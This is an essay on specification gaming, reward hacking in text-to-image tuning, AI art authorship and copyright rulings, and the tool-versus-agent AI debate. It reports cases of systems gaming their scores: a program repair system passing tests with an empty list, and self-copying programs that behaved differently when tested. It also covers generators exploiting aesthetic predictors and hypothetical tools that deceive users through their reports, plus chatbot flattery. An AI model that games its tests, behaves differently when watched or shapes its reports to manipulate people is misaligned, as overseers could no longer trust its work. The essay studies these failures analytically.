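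Many of the creatures swam or crawled convincingly, but some of the early ones were tall, rigid towers that fell over. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that Sims got these towers when he scored creatures by their average speed over the ground. A uniform pole of height *h* that topples without sliding moves its centre of mass sideways by *h*/2. If the score follows the centre of mass, a ten-second trial gives an average speed of *h*/20 per second, so doubling the height doubles the score. Some towers also somersaulted, which took them further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle on the ground before the scoring began.

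Other creatures relied on mistakes in the simulation. Small errors built up when a body part moved very fast, so swimmers that twitched their small parts shot through the water. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, and a bug in the collision code threw them into the air.

Peter Krcah later tried to breed jumpers using different software. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and sometimes got tall towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures scored nearly ten times better than before without jumping. They were long poles with a heavy "head" on top, which kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

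Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories like these, received 90 submissions and published 32. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, had to fix a sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so a version that always returned an empty list passed. In another experiment, simulated animals seemed to learn which foods were poisonous while ignoring most of their sensory input. Food and poison had always alternated, so the animals could do well by alternating between eating and not eating. The researchers fixed this by shuffling the order.

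The collection is good evidence that this can happen in many kinds of systems, but it can't show how often, because the editors picked the most striking cases. Judging from experience rather than a count, they say the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

### Critics that evolved along with the music

People can agree on how to measure speed but not beauty, which some artists have tried to score with formulas. Galanter mentions NEvAr, a system by Penousal Machado and Amílcar Cardoso that scores images by a ratio of complexity measures, in the tradition of Birkhoff's formula, order divided by complexity.

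Todd and Werner tried to avoid a fixed formula by evolving two populations, composers and critics that judged the composers' music. Galanter reports that a consistent taste emerged but neither resembled nor appealed to human taste, and that other experiments with evolved taste have ended the same way.

That is roughly what to expect if nothing connects the critics to human listeners, because the critics and composers can come to agree on almost any kind of music. Todd and Werner intended the procedure, but the taste it produced wasn't theirs or anybody else's. Agreement among judges is therefore not enough to show that a score measures what people care about.

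### Image generators tuned on a score

In 1991 Sims suggested recording people's choices over many evolutions and building a system that could generalise from them and make successful images itself, though he expected this to be difficult. Developers now do something similar with a reward model, a neural network trained on people's judgements of pictures to predict how much they would like a new one. They use reinforcement learning with this model to tune an image generator, a network that makes pictures from written prompts. The generator makes a batch of pictures, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the generator so that high-scoring pictures become more likely. The score serves as a fitness function, although the training program changes one network instead of breeding a population.

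The results can go wrong in much the same way. Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, tuned the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a popular aesthetic predictor, which rates a picture without considering the prompt. Then they measured the pictures in other ways:

| Measure | Before tuning | After 50 updates | After 200 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aesthetic score (the training target) | 5.16 | 8.84 | 9.66 |
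| Match between picture and prompt (CLIPScore) | 0.239 | 0.155 | 0.099 |
| Predicted human preference (PickScore) | 20.62 | 19.90 | 18.43 |
| Diversity | 0.568 | 0.200 | 0.192 |

More than four-fifths of the gain in the aesthetic score came in the first 50 updates. After that the score rose slowly, while the pictures continued to match the prompts less and less. As a safeguard, the method moves a picture towards a higher score only when the gain outweighs a penalty for the size of the move. But Saini and colleagues point out that this cannot prevent the failure, because it takes into account only the score used in training. They write that every other measure collapsed, which is a slight overstatement, since HPSv3 only fell from −6.58 to −6.71.

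The choice of score made a large difference. When Saini and colleagues instead trained the same generator for 200 updates on PickScore, the match with the prompts improved to 0.270 and the aesthetic score rose to 6.22, but diversity still fell to 0.238.

Tuning on an aesthetic score doesn't always end this way. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports a method that kept 99.2% of a generator's diversity on one measure while raising the aesthetic score, and none of the other reward scores fell on average. The two experiments used different generators and methods, so they don't show which difference mattered.

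Part of the trouble is that the predictors miss faults that people notice at once. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, collected 202 pairs of pictures in which one had a visible defect, such as a distorted object, and the other did not. An aesthetic predictor gave the clean picture the higher score in only 84 pairs, fewer than the 101 expected by chance. Generators tuned on several other scores produced duplicated limbs and, in one case, merged a human body with a bear's head.

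A predictor can also work as its makers intended and still frustrate the person using the generator. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, asked generators for pictures that were deliberately blurred, dark, clashing or sad. Versions tuned for general appeal mostly followed these requests less well than the versions they were tuned from. One heavily tuned generator could produce happy faces on request but usually failed at angry, frightened and sad ones. HPSv3, the preference score they studied most closely, gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while typical polished AI images can reach 10 to 15. HPSv3's developers trained it only on pairs of pictures where annotators agreed almost completely, which removed most of the evidence of unusual taste.

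So a picture from a tuned generator may reflect the preferences of annotators and developers more than those of the person who typed the prompt. Guo and colleagues object that this imposes an average taste on individuals. Their objection is strongest when the user explicitly asks for something ugly, because defaulting to attractive pictures is easier to defend when the prompt leaves the style open.

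### What is pursuing the score?

There is a good case that selection pursues its score. When Krcah changed his rule to exclude towers, the next runs produced creatures that scored highly in another way, still without jumping. Someone who expected the process to produce whatever scored best, tricks included, would have predicted this better than someone who asked what Krcah wanted. The process also has feedback, because the scores in one generation determine which genotypes the program copies into the next.

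This pursuit is limited because selection compares only the candidates that already exist. It may eliminate a half-formed leg that slows a creature down, even if a few more mutations would make the leg useful. Selection also depends on scores from a rule that someone wrote. Lehman and colleagues call evolution creative, but they accept that it lacks foresight and intentions.

Whether the selected thing pursues anything is a separate question. The falling tower does not, because nothing in it responds to its speed. If someone propped it up, it would stand there for the whole ten seconds.

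Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each new mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the copying rates rose again. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test's unchanging inputs, and they resumed once they were back in the population. They needed no idea of a test or a tester to do this, though it looks like deceit from the outside. Only the fast mutants that happened to stop when they received those inputs survived.

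Sims also bred creatures that followed a light, scoring them by how quickly they approached it from several directions. The best ones turned whenever someone moved the light, so by the 1943 definition they did have a goal. That goal differed from the score, because a creature steered towards the light and had no access to its average speed over several trials. Reversing the signals from its light sensors would make it steer away from the light, even though its ancestors had survived by approaching lights, so the history of selection doesn't establish what a creature is pursuing.

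A tuned image generator is more like the tower than the light-follower. If the developers deleted the aesthetic predictor after training, the generator would keep making the same kind of picture, because it doesn't use the predictor to make pictures. Selection can also produce a system that searches for ways to reach a goal, which researchers call learned optimisation. A high score alone doesn't show that this has happened, because the falling towers scored highly too.

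## Neural networks, prompts and copyright, 2014 to 2026

Before developers can tune an image generator on a score, they have to train it to make pictures at all. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal published a way to do this with two neural networks, called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives a mixture of generated pictures and real ones, such as scans of paintings, and estimates the probability that each is real. Both networks train on one score:

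min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here *x* is a real picture, *z* is the list of random numbers, *G(z)* is the picture the generator makes from it, *D* is the discriminator's estimate and *E* is an average over many pictures. The training program adjusts the discriminator to raise the score and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator gives a real portrait 0.9 and a fake 0.2, the score, using natural logarithms, is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or −0.33. If the generator improves until its fake gets 0.6, the score falls to −1.02. If the discriminator can only guess and gives every picture 0.5, the score is −1.39.

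McCormack and colleagues compare this to the older systems in which composers evolved alongside critics. A GAN stays much closer to human taste than those systems did, because its discriminator is continually trained on pictures that people made.

### Who made Edmond Belamy?

In October 2018 Christie's in New York sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, a blurred picture of a man in a dark coat, for $432,500, more than 40 times the estimate. The sellers were Obvious, a Paris collective of three people with backgrounds in machine learning, business and economics. They named the imaginary Belamy family after Goodfellow, whose name translates roughly as *bel ami* in French. They printed the formula above in the corner, where a painter would sign.

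The formula is a poor guide to who did what:

| Contributor | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | The GAN technique |
| Soumith Chintala | A working implementation for images |
| Robbie Barrat, aged 19 | Code based on Chintala's, and a trained network posted online |
| Portrait painters of several centuries | About 15,000 training pictures |
| The generator | The arrangement of marks in this picture |
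| Obvious | The imaginary family, the choice of picture, the print, the frame and the publicity |

Barrat put the Christie's portrait next to pictures from the network posted more than a year earlier, and asked on Twitter whether Obvious had really just used that network and sold the results. The open-source licence allowed Obvious to use the code, so the complaint was about credit and money, neither of which Barrat received from the sale.

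Before the auction, Hugo Caselles-Dupré of Obvious said that if the artist is whoever creates the image, then it was the machine, but if the artist is whoever has the vision and wants to share it, then it was Obvious. Obvious wanted accessible, framed portraits that looked like something from a museum. That vision describes a kind of picture but doesn't cover this particular face. Latham and Sims could at least claim credit for the breeding systems they had built. Obvious had adapted somebody else's system, so most of its claim to authorship rests on choosing and presenting the picture.

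Of all the available descriptions, "an algorithm made it" was the one that left the least room for Barrat.

### Calling the software a tool or an agent

Ziv Epstein, Sydney Levine, David Rand and Iyad Rahwan tested whether such descriptions affect credit in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). Participants read a story about an artwork made with AI and said how responsible each contributor was for what happened. The first study measured how humanlike each participant thought the software was. Those who thought it more humanlike gave it more responsibility and divided the credit differently among the humans.

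That result could have come from other differences between the participants, so in the second study Epstein and colleagues varied the wording. Some people read about software that an artist used as a tool, and others about software that acted as an agent. Those who read the agent version assigned less responsibility to the artist and more to the technologist who developed the software. An artist who presents a program as an agent may therefore receive less of the praise or blame for the result.

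These judgements were about short written stories and may not predict what a collector or a court would do. But the wording changed the answers, so people's willingness to credit a program isn't good evidence that the program is an agent.

In a later survey, *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz asked 155 knowledge workers about writing done with a partner. Participants consistently gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. The survey compared human and AI partners rather than different descriptions of the same software, so its result neither confirms nor contradicts the effect of wording.

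### How a prompt becomes a picture

By 2022 most attention had moved from GANs to text-to-image systems such as DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The user types a description, called a prompt, and the system returns pictures. The usual method, called diffusion, works roughly like this:

1. During training, a program takes a picture with a caption and mixes in a known amount of random noise, like static on a television screen.
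2. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the caption, and predicts the noise. The program compares the prediction with the noise it added and adjusts the network. It repeats this with a very large number of pictures.
3. To make a new picture, the program starts with nothing but noise. Another network converts the user's prompt into lists of numbers.
4. The first network predicts which part of the image is noise, given the prompt, and the program removes some of it. After a few dozen rounds, a clean picture remains.

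Many systems also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt, *e₁*, and one without it, *e₀*, and the program uses

e = e₀ + w (e₁ − e₀)

If the two predictions for a dot are 0.20 and 0.30 and the weight *w* is 7, the program uses 0.30 − 0.70, or −0.40. The prompt then affects the picture much more than it would without this weighting, but only in features that the network connects with its words. The starting noise strongly influences everything else, so a user who submits one prompt with four different seeds gets four different pictures.

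Noll's program placed its hundredth bar without checking the first ninety-nine. A diffusion model takes the whole unfinished picture as input at every step, so what it does next depends on what is already there. In 2021, Chenlin Meng and colleagues used this by adding noise to crude coloured strokes that a user had painted and letting the model turn them into a realistic picture. Similarly, if someone smeared green paint across a half-finished street scene, later steps might turn the smear into a hedge.

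This is error correction of the kind that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow described, and it makes sense to predict the steps by assuming that they lead to a plausible street. But the goal is modest. The program removes noise that it supplied itself, much as AARON corrected wobbles that it had added. The process also stops after a few seconds, so the model does not repair the finished picture if someone defaces it.

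### Social beings and mimics

In *Can Computers Create Art?*, the computer scientist Hertzmann (2018) argued that the mechanics of making a work matter less than the relationships around it. He saw art mainly as an interaction between people. In his view, computers can't be artists for much the same reason that people "do not give gifts to their coffeemakers or marry their cars". He held that any human can make art, because humans are social creatures.

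Hertzmann supports the more practical half of his case, that AI will be a tool for artists, with the history of photography. In 1839 the painter Paul Delaroche supposedly declared that painting was dead. Twenty years later Baudelaire warned that photography would corrupt art. Photographers did not win secure standing as artists until about 1910, when an American museum first held a photography exhibition. By then the camera had taken over portraits and souvenirs and pushed painters towards abstraction. He expects AI to follow the same course. The comparison is good evidence that early hostility to a machine doesn't last, but it is weaker on who makes the choices. A photographer picks the spot, the angle and the moment, while someone who writes a short prompt may leave all the equivalent choices to the model.

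Hertzmann also accepts an odd consequence of the social theory, that a future AI could become an artist if people came to treat it as a true social agent. This may happen because the AI has changed or only because people's attitudes have, and Hertzmann warns of dangers in accepting software as an artist too eagerly. Being a social creature is also not enough to make someone the artist, since other people got the credit for the work of LeWitt's drafters and Cattelan's sculptor, who were as social as anyone.

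McCormack and colleagues think artistic recognition could come before legal standing. Their example is Albert Namatjira, an Aboriginal Australian who painted landscapes in a European style. In 1957, admirers of his work honoured him with Australian citizenship, which most Aboriginal people did not have. They suggest that robots might gain standing the same way, by making art in a style that the culture already approves of. After Namatjira's death, the state sold the rights to his paintings for very little money without consulting his family. Namatjira was as much a person before 1957 as after it, which is a good reason to treat who gets recognised and who has goals as separate questions.

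McCormack and colleagues object to GANs mainly because GANs mimic. Some flowers attract pollinators by imitating signals that the insects already respond to, and in their view a GAN attracts people by imitating qualities that people already value in paintings. Human artists also draw on nature, conversation and feelings, which a GAN cannot access. McCormack and colleagues add that the training collection is tiny and highly curated compared with human experience.

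The remark about size is out of date, since the developers of Stable Diffusion drew its training pictures from a collection of more than five billion captioned images. The remark about experience still has force, because a caption such as "rainy street" doesn't give a model the experience of being in the rain. But whether something mimics is weak evidence of whether it has goals. An art forger mimics other artists in pursuit of definite goals, and Tinguely's drawing machines had no goals although they imitated nobody in particular.

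### Counting the choices

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang proposed a more measurable test in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, published in The New Yorker in 2024. He argued that art results from making many choices. Writing a ten-thousand-word story takes about ten thousand choices, while typing a hundred-word prompt takes about a hundred. The model has to fill in the rest, either by averaging the choices other people have made or by imitating a particular style.

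The information measure from the dice games supports Chiang, at least on the size of the gap. English prose carries roughly one bit per character, so a prompt of a hundred words might carry 600 bits, while a saved picture of 200 kilobytes takes up 1.6 million bits. Most of the picture's bits record fine texture that no painter would think about either, so the ratio exaggerates the gap, but the gap would still be large after a generous allowance for that texture.

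Chiang makes an exception for people who work hard at it, such as the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to arrive at 20 for an exhibition. Picking 20 pictures out of 100,000 carries at most 271 bits, or under 14 per picture, about as much as four throws in the waltz game. The final selection therefore adds little, so if Miller's claim is strong, it must come mostly from the prompts and revisions he made along the way.

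Counting choices works poorly for the art of the past century. Duchamp made few choices when he dropped three threads, and fewer when he bought a urinal. Chiang could reply that Duchamp thought hard about those choices, but so can someone writing a prompt. It seems more useful to ask which features of the work a person's choices determined. A hundred words that specify the position of every figure give more control over a composition than a thousand words about mood.

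Chiang also argues that a language model has no desire to communicate anything, unlike a dog that is happy to see its owner. This argument resembles Anscomb's objection to crediting AICAN, and it applies however long the prompt is. It rules out the model as an artist but doesn't affect the prompter's claim to be one.

### A garden instead of a tool

Young and Terrone (2024), in *Growing the Image*, reject both usual descriptions of Midjourney. They argue that it is not an agent, because there is no reason to think it has mental states. They also argue that working without direct control is not enough to earn it credit. Nobody credits the wine when one person pours it and another photographs the splashes, even though neither person controls the ripples.

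They deny that Midjourney is a tool because of the way it is unpredictable. Its users can never be sure what will come out, even when it is working properly, whereas a drum machine that does something unexpected is broken. A watercolourist can't predict how each drop will spread, but still decides where the houses go.

Young and Terrone compare using Midjourney to gardening. A gardener plants, waits and prunes what comes up. She can coax a rose but can't shape it as she would fold paper. A prompter similarly types, waits and revises. On this view, Midjourney is a medium like marble or oil paint, but one that does part of the shaping itself. Young and Terrone answer the objection that Pollock's paint was also hard to control by saying that painters can choose to work unpredictably, while users of generative AI have no other way to work.

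The comparison describes the experience of prompting well. The argument against calling image generators tools seems to fail, though, because dice are also reliably unpredictable, and have to be to work, yet people call them tools. The claim that unpredictability is unavoidable is also doubtful. With Stable Diffusion, a user who keeps the same model, prompt, settings and seed normally gets the same picture again. The user still lacks a way to specify the picture in advance, but that depends on the system. Young and Terrone say that nobody can ask for a sunflower that fills exactly one third of the canvas, but when they wrote, add-ons could already make Stable Diffusion follow an outline the user had drawn.

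In one respect, a garden is more like an agent than Midjourney is, because a bush grows back towards the light after a gardener cuts it.

### The Copyright Office looks for control

Copyright offices and courts have to settle the matter because they must decide who may stop others from copying a picture. American law first addressed it in relation to photography. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a lithographic company argued that a photograph of Oscar Wilde was made by a machine and had no human author. The Supreme Court disagreed and called the photograph the product of the photographer Sarony's "intellectual invention", according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light.

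In 1965, around the time it dealt with Noll's calculated picture, the US Copyright Office asked whether the computer was "merely being an assisting instrument" or whether a machine had conceived and executed the expression. The Office did not always apply this distinction strictly. McCormack and colleagues report that in 1984 it listed a program called Racter as an author of the book *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, though not as the owner of the copyright.

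After receiving more than 10,000 public comments, the Office set out its current position in January 2025. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) covers several ways of working with AI:

- A person who uses AI only for assistance keeps the copyright as usual.
- A person whose own drawing or text remains visible in the output has copyright in that part.
- A person who arranges or modifies generated material creatively has copyright in the arrangement or the changes. The author of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* kept the rights to its text and layout on this basis, but not to its Midjourney images.
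- A person who only writes prompts has no copyright in the output, given how the generally available systems of the time worked.

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but leaves the idea free for anyone to use. The US Copyright Office treats prompts as instructions that convey ideas. It illustrated this with a detailed prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, size, pose or expression, and the generated picture included a human hand that the prompt had not mentioned.

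Defenders of prompting answered that artists have always relied on accidents, and gave Pollock as an example. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the Office rejected the comparison because Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and where each addition went, and carried out those choices with his own body. The Office cared about how much a person controls the result, and thought that unpredictability need not matter. Galanter excludes Pollock from generative art for a similar reason. Pollock never handed his decisions to an external system, which also makes his paintings easy to protect by copyright.

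Copyright may still protect some generative art. Noll could not predict where a bar would fall, but he had written all the rules that placed it, whereas someone who prompts a model writes none of the rules it uses to draw fur from the word "cat".

The Office also held that repeatedly revising a prompt makes no difference. It compared this to rolling dice again, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. The comparison fits someone who resubmits the same words. But someone who sees that the cat is too small and asks for a close-up has changed the odds, which a dice player can't do. Whether this amounts to enough control is a matter of degree, and the Office left room for the answer to change. Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which the Office allowed that users might someday have so much control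 that the system's part became "rote or mechanical".

Kent Keirsey's *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, registered the day after the report's publication, is an example of what the Office accepts. Keirsey made the picture by selecting regions of a generated image and having the software replace them, about 35 times. The Office registered his selection and arrangement of the pieces.

### The machine as sole author: Thaler

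The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named a program, his "Creativity Machine", as its author. The Office refused, and in August 2023 Judge Beryl Howell upheld the refusal and called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright", according to IPWatchdog's *DC Court Says No Copyright Registration for Works Created by Generative AI* (2023).

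The federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025, relying mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act, which has provisions that make sense only for people. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren, and an application has to give the author's nationality or domicile. The Supreme Court declined to review the case on 2 March 2026, leaving the ruling in place (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*).

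Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, since he had built and run the machine. The appeals court would not consider this because he had given up the point earlier. The case therefore doesn't settle how much a human has to contribute.

It settles even less about whether a machine can be an agent. The Congressional Research Service lists earlier cases in which American courts insisted on a human being. They held that a monkey that took photographs of itself could not sue under the Copyright Act, that nobody could copyright a living garden, and that a book supposedly inspired by celestial beings needed some human authorship to qualify. A monkey pursues goals all day long, while a garden as a whole has none, and copyright law had no place for either as an author. (The garden, a wildflower display in Chicago, is bad news for any prompter who hopes to use Young and Terrone's comparison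 in court.)

### 624 prompts: Allen

Jason Allen's case is about the human contribution to an AI-generated image. His Midjourney picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and he applied to register it that September without mentioning AI. The Copyright Office learned about Midjourney from the press coverage. Allen then explained that he had entered prompts at least 624 times, receiving four candidate images each time. He chose one, had Midjourney make variations, picked an acceptable version, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it.

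The Office was willing to register his own changes if he disclaimed the image Midjourney had generated. He refused and sued. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) presents the government's side of the case and is not a ruling.

Its lawyers compare Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. They also cite how Midjourney handles specific instructions. A prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy. The prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve different owls. Midjourney warned in its own instructions that asking for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake.

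Allen replied that artists may adopt accidents as their own. He relied on a 1951 decision about engraved copies of paintings. The court in that case imagined a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder and who decides to keep the result. The government answered that the slip comes from the copyist's own hand, so the decision doesn't let anyone adopt what somebody or something else has made. Allen conceded in his filing that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

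The government's argument about selection is strong, because choosing one picture from 2,496 carries at most 11.3 bits of information, less than four throws in the waltz game. Its argument about the 624 prompts is less convincing. The lawyers write that nothing in the record suggests that the first 623 affected how Midjourney processed the last one. That is probably true, but the earlier prompts presumably affected what Allen typed, much as each trial picture affected how Noll revised his program.

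It is hard to judge how much Allen controlled the image, because he would not show the Office his prompts. He said that revealing them could be like explaining a magic trick. A final prompt that specified the figures, the dresses and the light would have been much better evidence of control than his count of 624 prompts.

The government's lawyers also limit their argument to Midjourney as it was in 2022. In a footnote, they exclude models released since early 2025, which let a user edit a picture step by step in plain English. A person who can say "move the window left" and get the same room with the window moved has control closer to a painter's, and the same principle could well lead to a different result in a future case.

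Allen's case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, is before Judge William J. Martínez in Colorado. As of June 2026, the last entry in Law360's listing of the case was the government's filing that January, and there seem to have been no reports of a decision since.

### A different answer in Beijing

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu*, a case about a picture of a young woman that Li had made with Stable Diffusion and posted online. Liu had used it to illustrate a poem without permission and without Li's watermark. The court held that Li was the author and ordered Liu to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

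Like the American courts, the Beijing court refused to treat the software as an author, reasoning that an AI model has no free will and that a person who generates a picture with one is using a tool. But it found enough human contribution in what Li had done, which the US Copyright Office would probably have called giving instructions. Li had chosen and ordered the prompt terms, set the technical parameters, and adjusted the terms and parameters after looking at the results until he was satisfied.

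American officials noticed that the same prompt produced different pictures, and concluded that the prompt did not determine the expression. The Beijing court, considering the same kind of system, found that Li's choices made a difference to the picture, because changing the prompt or the settings changed it. Both observations are correct, since a Midjourney prompt strongly influences a picture but leaves most of it open. The two sides disagree about how much influence makes someone an author.

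The Beijing ruling doesn't guarantee protection in China. In 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused it for Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs, because the designer could not produce records showing how she had adjusted and selected the pictures.

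## The argument over tool AI and agent AI, 2011 to 2026

Courts ask whether an image generator is a tool because they have to decide who owns a picture. The word came into use in AI safety in 2011, when Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell was assessing the Singularity Institute as a place to donate. The institute worked on preventing a future AI from destroying humanity. It expected such an AI to have a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much it is wanted, and to reshape the world to get the highest score. Karnofsky asked why anyone would build it that way when a program could predict the result of each action and print the answer.

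### The same calculation with two endings

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) described tools and agents as programs that start in the same way:

1. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data.
2. A tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely effects of the best action and what else scored well. An agent carries out the best action.

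His example of a tool was Google Maps. Suppose a driver can take a back road in 20 minutes or a motorway in 25. The program scores both routes and displays the back road. If she dislikes it, she changes the settings or ignores the advice. A self-driving car could use exactly the same scores and set off. Karnofsky argued that Google Maps has no overall quantity to maximise, and so no reason to trick the driver. (He granted that someone could fit a utility function to its behaviour, as to any behaviour.)

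Karnofsky thought nearly all software could run this way, and that people should by default picture artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a tool. He defined AGI as a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. If a program scores its options before acting, programmers can leave out the step where it acts. Some objected that a program would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that a tool could take its data as given and recommend collecting more.

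Karnofsky had developed the idea of such a tool in 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in an exchange published as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He called it "an enormously dangerous entity" in that exchange, because anyone who ran it could use it for their own aims, good or bad.

Tallinn's main objection was that the tool would be unstable. Anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best action and carried out the answer. In his example, the program kept querying the tool about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop would probably be easy. But he said that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless they connect the two, which no reasonable person would be tempted to do. Google had announced its self-driving car project the year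 before, which weakened his example.

A navigation program helps correct some errors even when a person is driving. When the driver misses a turn, the program calculates a new route from her current position. Together they keep reducing the distance to the destination, much as a torpedo does, although the driver chooses the destination.

### What to show the user

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the tool's second step was much harder than it sounded. A program searching for a good action can't check every possible plan, so it will settle on a good one that its methods happen to make easy to find. Researchers needed about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20. A tool that could beat such results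 would have to do original research and write its own programs. Yudkowsky therefore doubted that anyone could build one by running a human-style method of prediction on faster hardware.

Then someone has to judge the plan. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will supposedly cure cancer, nobody can work out by hand how the protein will fold. The user has to take the answer on trust. (Some answers escape this problem. Software can check a mathematical proof written in the right format, even if no person can follow it.)

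A programmer might respond by also scoring the tool on how well its users understand what will happen. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter to show how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that he will certainly die soon. He then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

A tool can do as much damage by leaving things out of its summary. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. The tool can't list every consequence of either plan because there are too many. To select the loss of the music for its summary, it needs some model of what people care about, and building that model is also the hard part of building a safe agent.

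In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) came close to saying that the summary was the whole problem. He pointed out that a real plan would consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, so users would depend on the summary to know what the plan was for. If the tool chose summaries that people would later agree were good, the top plan might be to kill everyone, summarised as "cure all humans". Armstrong saw one advantage in tools, which was that people following a tool's instructions to kill people one at a time would stop after the first few deaths, while an agent could carry out the whole plan. But he concluded that a tool would therefore produce only plans people wouldn't want to stop until it was too late.

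### Did they answer Karnofsky's proposal?

Karnofsky replied in the comments that his tool would print its results by a fixed procedure with no utility function behind it. Some of Armstrong's readers objected on similar grounds. They said that a tool reports which plans would score highest if someone carried them out, and doesn't choose its words to bring that about. The two designs maximise different things:

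best action = the *a* that maximises P(*a* is carried out)

best report = the *r* that maximises P(*r* is shown)

Here P is the score for the outcome. Suppose the driver distrusts back roads and takes the recommended one only half the time. An honest display then gets her there in 22.5 minutes on average, while a false message that the motorway is closed gets her there in 20. A program that scored reports by arrival time would therefore rank the false message first. If the program instead scores routes and prints the best one, it never calculates how she will react, so a false message would not improve its score.

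This is a good answer to Armstrong's argument about trickery, since a program that picks the best report is an agent whose actions are reports. It is less effective against Yudkowsky's argument. Google Maps can use a fixed display because its programmers knew in advance that every answer would be a route. A tool that gave advice about anything would need to be able to explain anything, and Yudkowsky thought this would be hard without reasoning about what people will understand. Karnofsky answered that software developers had repeatedly built interfaces that make complicated calculations understandable. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms and could hardly explain its recommendations.

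Later events favour Yudkowsky here. Chatbots can explain almost anything, partly because their developers trained them on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the score depend on the reader's reaction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it had made the chatbot too flattering. The flattery was much less serious than the murderous plans Armstrong described, but it had the same cause.

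### Pressure to act

People might not stick to tools even if tools were safer. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would be both cheaper and more intelligent.

The argument about cost is that people are slow. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time each decision takes, and the computer's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

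1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a trader takes up half the time, making the program ten times faster speeds up the whole process only 1.8 times, and even an infinitely fast program would only double its speed. The faster the program, the more a firm gains by removing the trader. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, humans at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, in Branwen's account, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

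Chess suits this argument unusually well because the rules define winning. A person who approves building plans knows what she wants, and a faster program doesn't replace that knowledge. But Branwen's broader point holds for many products. For example, people who ask for directions want to get to their destination and would be happy not to drive.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can choose what to do. Suppose a chemist wants to find a material's melting point, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. She needs only ten tests if she always tests the middle of the remaining range, but about 2,000 to narrow the range to one degree on average if she tests temperatures at random.

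Branwen counted many other things as actions, such as the "attention" by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input. This stretches the word "action", because attention changes nothing outside the program, and a tool in Karnofsky's sense could use as much of it as its designers liked. Branwen's argument is strongest when the data has to come from the world, because a tool can recommend the next test but has to wait for the chemist to run it.

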